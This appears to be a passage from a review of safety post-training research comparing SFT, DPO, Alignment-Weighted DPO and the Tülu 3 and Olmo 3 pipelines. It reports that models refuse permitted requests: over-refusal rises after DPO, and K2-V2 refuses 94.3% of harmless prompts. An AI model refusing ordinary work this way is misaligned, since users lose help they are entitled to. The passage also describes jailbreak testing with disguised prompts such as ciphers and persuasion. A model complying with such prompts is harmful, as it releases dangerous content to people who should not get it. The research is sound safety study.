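According to the abstract, the combination of SFT and DPO scored best on every measure, but it scored 4 points lower on harmlessness than SFT alone. With only 50 prompts per measure, that is a difference of two answers. DPO also had one pass through the data, using LoRA, while SFT had two.

The scoring is a bigger weakness. A reward model gave each answer a single number for overall quality, and Pant chose the cutoffs after inspecting a range of outputs. An answer to a harmful prompt counted as harmful if it scored below −3. A model of this size writes a lot of incoherent text, which can score that low without being dangerous.

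The evidence from larger models is clearer. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety examples, then ran DPO on preference pairs from BeaverTails. They tested the models on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, both in their original form and in 20 variations, including slang, persuasion, ciphers and other languages.

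| Model | Attack success, safety SFT | Attack success, then DPO | MMLU, safety SFT | MMLU, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% | 9.1% | 43.8% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 1.0% | 52.0% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 1.0% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2% | 3.8% | 48.3% | 41.5% |

DPO removed between 65% and 91% of the successful attacks that remained after SFT. It also reduced general ability somewhat, most of all on Mistral, where MMLU accuracy fell from 48.32% to 41.45%. The 41.45% may be a copying error, because the paper reports the same mean and spread for Llama-2-7B after DPO. The two models whose figures are not duplicated lost 1.4 and 2.5 points.

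The second stage added new data and more training as well as a new loss. The comparison doesn't include another round of SFT on the chosen BeaverTails answers, which would show how much the new loss alone contributed.

Preference training can increase over-refusal. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model that had already gone through safety SFT served as both the starting point and the reference for DPO. DPO improved safety on two test sets, but accuracy on an over-refusal test fell from 91.84% to 80.67%, meaning wrongful refusals rose from about 8% to 19%. The preference stage needs its own harmless prompts, even if the supervised stage had plenty.

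### Weighting the reasoning and the answer separately

Hu and colleagues also wanted their models to work out why a request is harmful before refusing it. They suspected that ordinary refusals involve little reasoning, and tested this by disabling the attention heads that best predicted whether an answer was correct. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, while its answers to the safety prompts stayed almost entirely safe. This is only suggestive, because a model that reasons worse may also be worse at writing a usable harmful answer.

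GPT-4o added an explanation to each of the 20,000 SFT examples. Before any preference training, attacks on Mistral succeeded 6.6% of the time after safety SFT with explanations, compared with 30.2% without them. MMLU accuracy was also higher with explanations, at 55.4%.

In about 15% of the remaining failures, the two parts of the output disagreed. Either sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer, or faulty reasoning led to a safe one. Ordinary DPO applies one preference to the whole text, so it can't correct one part and leave the other alone. Alignment-Weighted DPO calculates a DPO loss for each part and adds them:

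loss = w₁ · loss(reasoning) + w₂ · loss(answer)

To build the pairs, the researchers have the model write five outputs for each disguised harmful prompt. A judge scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the whole output from 0 to 1, and the researchers pair outputs whose overall scores differ by more than 0.5. The reasoning and the answer each get a weight equal to their share of the difference in harm. If the rejected output scores 0.3 for its reasoning and 0.9 for its answer, and the chosen output scores 0.1 for both, the differences are 0.2 and 0.8. These add up to 1, so the weights are also 0.2 and 0.8, and most of the correction goes to the answer.

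The formula can produce a negative weight. If the chosen output's reasoning scores 0.5 instead, which is lower than the rejected output's score, the weights become −0.33 and 1.33. The negative weight correctly pushes the model away from the faulty reasoning, but that term of the loss has no lower limit, so it keeps pushing indefinitely. The researchers multiply both weights by 0.2 to stabilize training, which would slow this effect but not remove it.

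After SFT with explanations, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 5.4%. Ordinary DPO on the new pairs reduced it to 1.8%, and the weighted version reduced it to 0.8%. Ordinary DPO accounts for more than three-quarters of the improvement. About four-fifths of the gap between the two DPO versions comes from ciphers and other encoded prompts. Their MMLU accuracy was nearly equal, at 57.7% and 58.3%.

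The learning rate mattered more than the weighting. The next table gives results for the weighted method on Llama-3.2-3B.

| Learning rate | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.6% | 51.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6% | 51.4% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9% | 50.7% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.6% | 48.5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.9% | 26.1% |

Preference training changed almost nothing at the lowest learning rate. At the highest, the model did little better than guessing on MMLU and gained almost none of the safety it could have. The useful learning rates keep the model close to the SFT model, and within that range each gain in safety came with some loss of knowledge.

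Building the pairs took the most time, so Hu and colleagues tried reusing the pairs made with Llama-2-7B to train three other models. Attacks succeeded 1.7% to 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% to 0.9% when each model had its own pairs. The source of the pairs may not explain the whole gap, because the attack success rate for Llama-3.2-3B was 1.85% both with the borrowed pairs and with its own pairs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

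A rival method called STAIR, which repeats SFT and DPO for three rounds, produced a safer and more capable model than one round of SFT and weighted DPO when both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. STAIR reached an attack success rate of 1.3% and an MMLU score of 71.3%, compared with 2.9% and 65.3% for the single round. The single round requires less training, and from the base model it achieved the lowest attack success rate of all (0.8%), but its MMLU score was only 58.3%.

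### Safety scores after each stage

All these experiments used preference data aimed at safety. A general-purpose assistant also has to learn mathematics, programming and conversation in the same stage, and two papers from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI show what happens then. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant built on Llama 3.1, which newer models have since overtaken. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a later family trained from scratch, with Instruct models that answer directly and Think models that reason first.

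Both projects used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, such as the solution to an equation, and rewards correct ones. Olmo 3 also used a judge model to score ordinary conversation.

| Model | SFT prompts | Of which safety | DPO prompts | Of which safety | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 939,344 | 11.8% | 425,145 | 15.0% | Mathematics, precise instructions |
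| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2,152,112 | 5.1% | 259,922 | 10.3% | 171,950 prompts, no safety category |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2,268,468 | 4.0% | 200,000 | 5.9% | 104,869 prompts, no safety category |

(The Tülu 3 DPO count covers several model sizes, and no single model used every prompt.)

The next table gives each model's average on six safety tests, where higher is safer.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
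|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

DPO lowered the average in four of the seven models, by 2.2 to 5.9 points. All five models that answer directly were less safe after DPO than after SFT, while both reasoning models, which had started out much less safe, became safer. Safety made up a larger share of the DPO data than of the SFT data in every case, so a shortage of safety prompts can't explain the losses.

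The developers had good reasons to accept the trade. DPO raised the 70B Tülu model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 26.3% to 49.6%, and Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B's score on a mathematics competition from 12.7% to 35.2%. More SFT would not have produced the same gains. Ettinger and colleagues started with a 7B model that averaged 70.3 on ten general tests. Its average fell to 64.5 when they continued SFT on the chosen answers from their Think pairs, but rose to 72.9 when they used DPO on the full pairs instead.

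### Why preference training can undo refusals

Most of the loss in Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B came from disguised requests. WildJailbreak's test set contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests written in the same style.

| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests refused | 83.5% | 51.5% | 60.5% |
| Similar harmless requests answered | 86.9% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

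DPO cut over-refusal on WildJailbreak from 13.1% to 0.4%, but the model also stopped refusing about a third of the disguised harmful requests. The published average shows little of this change. It first averages the two rows, so a 32-point fall on harmful requests and a 12.7-point rise on harmless ones become a fall of less than 10 points. It then averages that result with five other tests, so WildJailbreak lowers the published average by only 1.6 points.

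The answers in the DPO pairs probably caused much of the change. For many prompts, Ettinger and colleagues followed the delta-learning approach, taking the chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B refuses only 25.7% of the disguised harmful requests and answers 99.3% of the harmless ones, and DPO moved Olmo closer to Qwen3-32B on both measures. Ettinger and colleagues don't draw this connection, but Geng and colleagues saw a similar loss of resistance when an easily attacked model wrote the chosen answers.

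Pairs ranked by a judge can have the same effect. Suppose a user asks for a burglary guide in the form of a short story. One model refuses, and another writes a lively story with accurate details. A judge looking for helpful, complete answers may prefer the story, and DPO then directly lowers the probability of the refusal. Because refusals start with such similar wording, this can also make many other refusals less likely. SFT on helpful answers doesn't directly lower the probability of refusals, because its training data has no rejected responses.

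Losing some of these refusals may have done no harm. Ettinger and colleagues score WildJailbreak and two other tests of disguised or manipulative prompts by whether the model refuses, and the 32B model's scores fell on all three after DPO. On the two tests they score by whether the answer is unsafe, the safety score rose from 90.5% to 93.9% (HarmBench) and slipped from 98.9% to 98.3% (WildGuard-Test). A model that replaces refusals with safe advice would produce this pattern. But on StrongReject, where a classifier rates how far the model complies with forbidden requests, the safety score fell from 95.5% to 89.3%, so at least some of the new compliance was probably harmful.

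The Think models already refused less often before DPO. The 32B version refused only 17.6% of the disguised harmful requests after SFT and 17.5% after DPO. The SFT answers to its safety prompts came from DeepSeek-R1, and a 32B model distilled from R1 refuses only 13.7%. Olmo 3 Instruct took its safety prompts from the same three collections but refused far more often after SFT, so the answers seem to have mattered more than the prompts. However, the Instruct models also skip the reasoning step, which could explain some of the difference.

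Longer reinforcement learning changed the 32B Think model much more than DPO did. The researchers extended training from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Its safety average rose from 68.8 to 83.6. It refused 71.7% of disguised harmful requests, up from 25.6%, but the share of similar harmless requests it answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%.

This happened even though the reinforcement learning data had no safety category. One possible source is the general conversation data, which includes 7,129 prompts from Tülu 3's SFT set. About 12% of that set is safety prompts, so the judge may have rewarded some refusals. Repeating the run without those prompts would test this.

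A model can also reach a high average after the last stage by refusing indiscriminately. K2-V2 Instruct, an open 70B model in the same comparison, scored 88.5, higher than Olmo 3.1 Think. It refused 99.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests, but also 94.3% of the harmless ones.

### What leading laboratories disclose

Outsiders can follow these changes because the Allen Institute released its data and the model from every stage. Most developers release much less. Ettinger and colleagues contrast fully open projects such as their own with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the finished model but not the training data or intermediate versions. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, came with its post-training data.

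Laboratories sometimes describe a method without releasing what others need to reproduce it. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models to reason about safety before answering. Hu and colleagues cite it as a precursor to their own work and complain that the training data for such studies is often private. Similarly, the scoring rule in OpenAI's 2025 paper on safe-completions isn't enough to determine how many safety examples each stage used or how the model's refusals changed from one stage to the next.

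Outsiders can measure the safety of a finished closed model, but they can't tell how much of that safety came from SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning. They also can't check whether a later training stage removed refusals that an earlier one had taught, as happened in Tülu 3.
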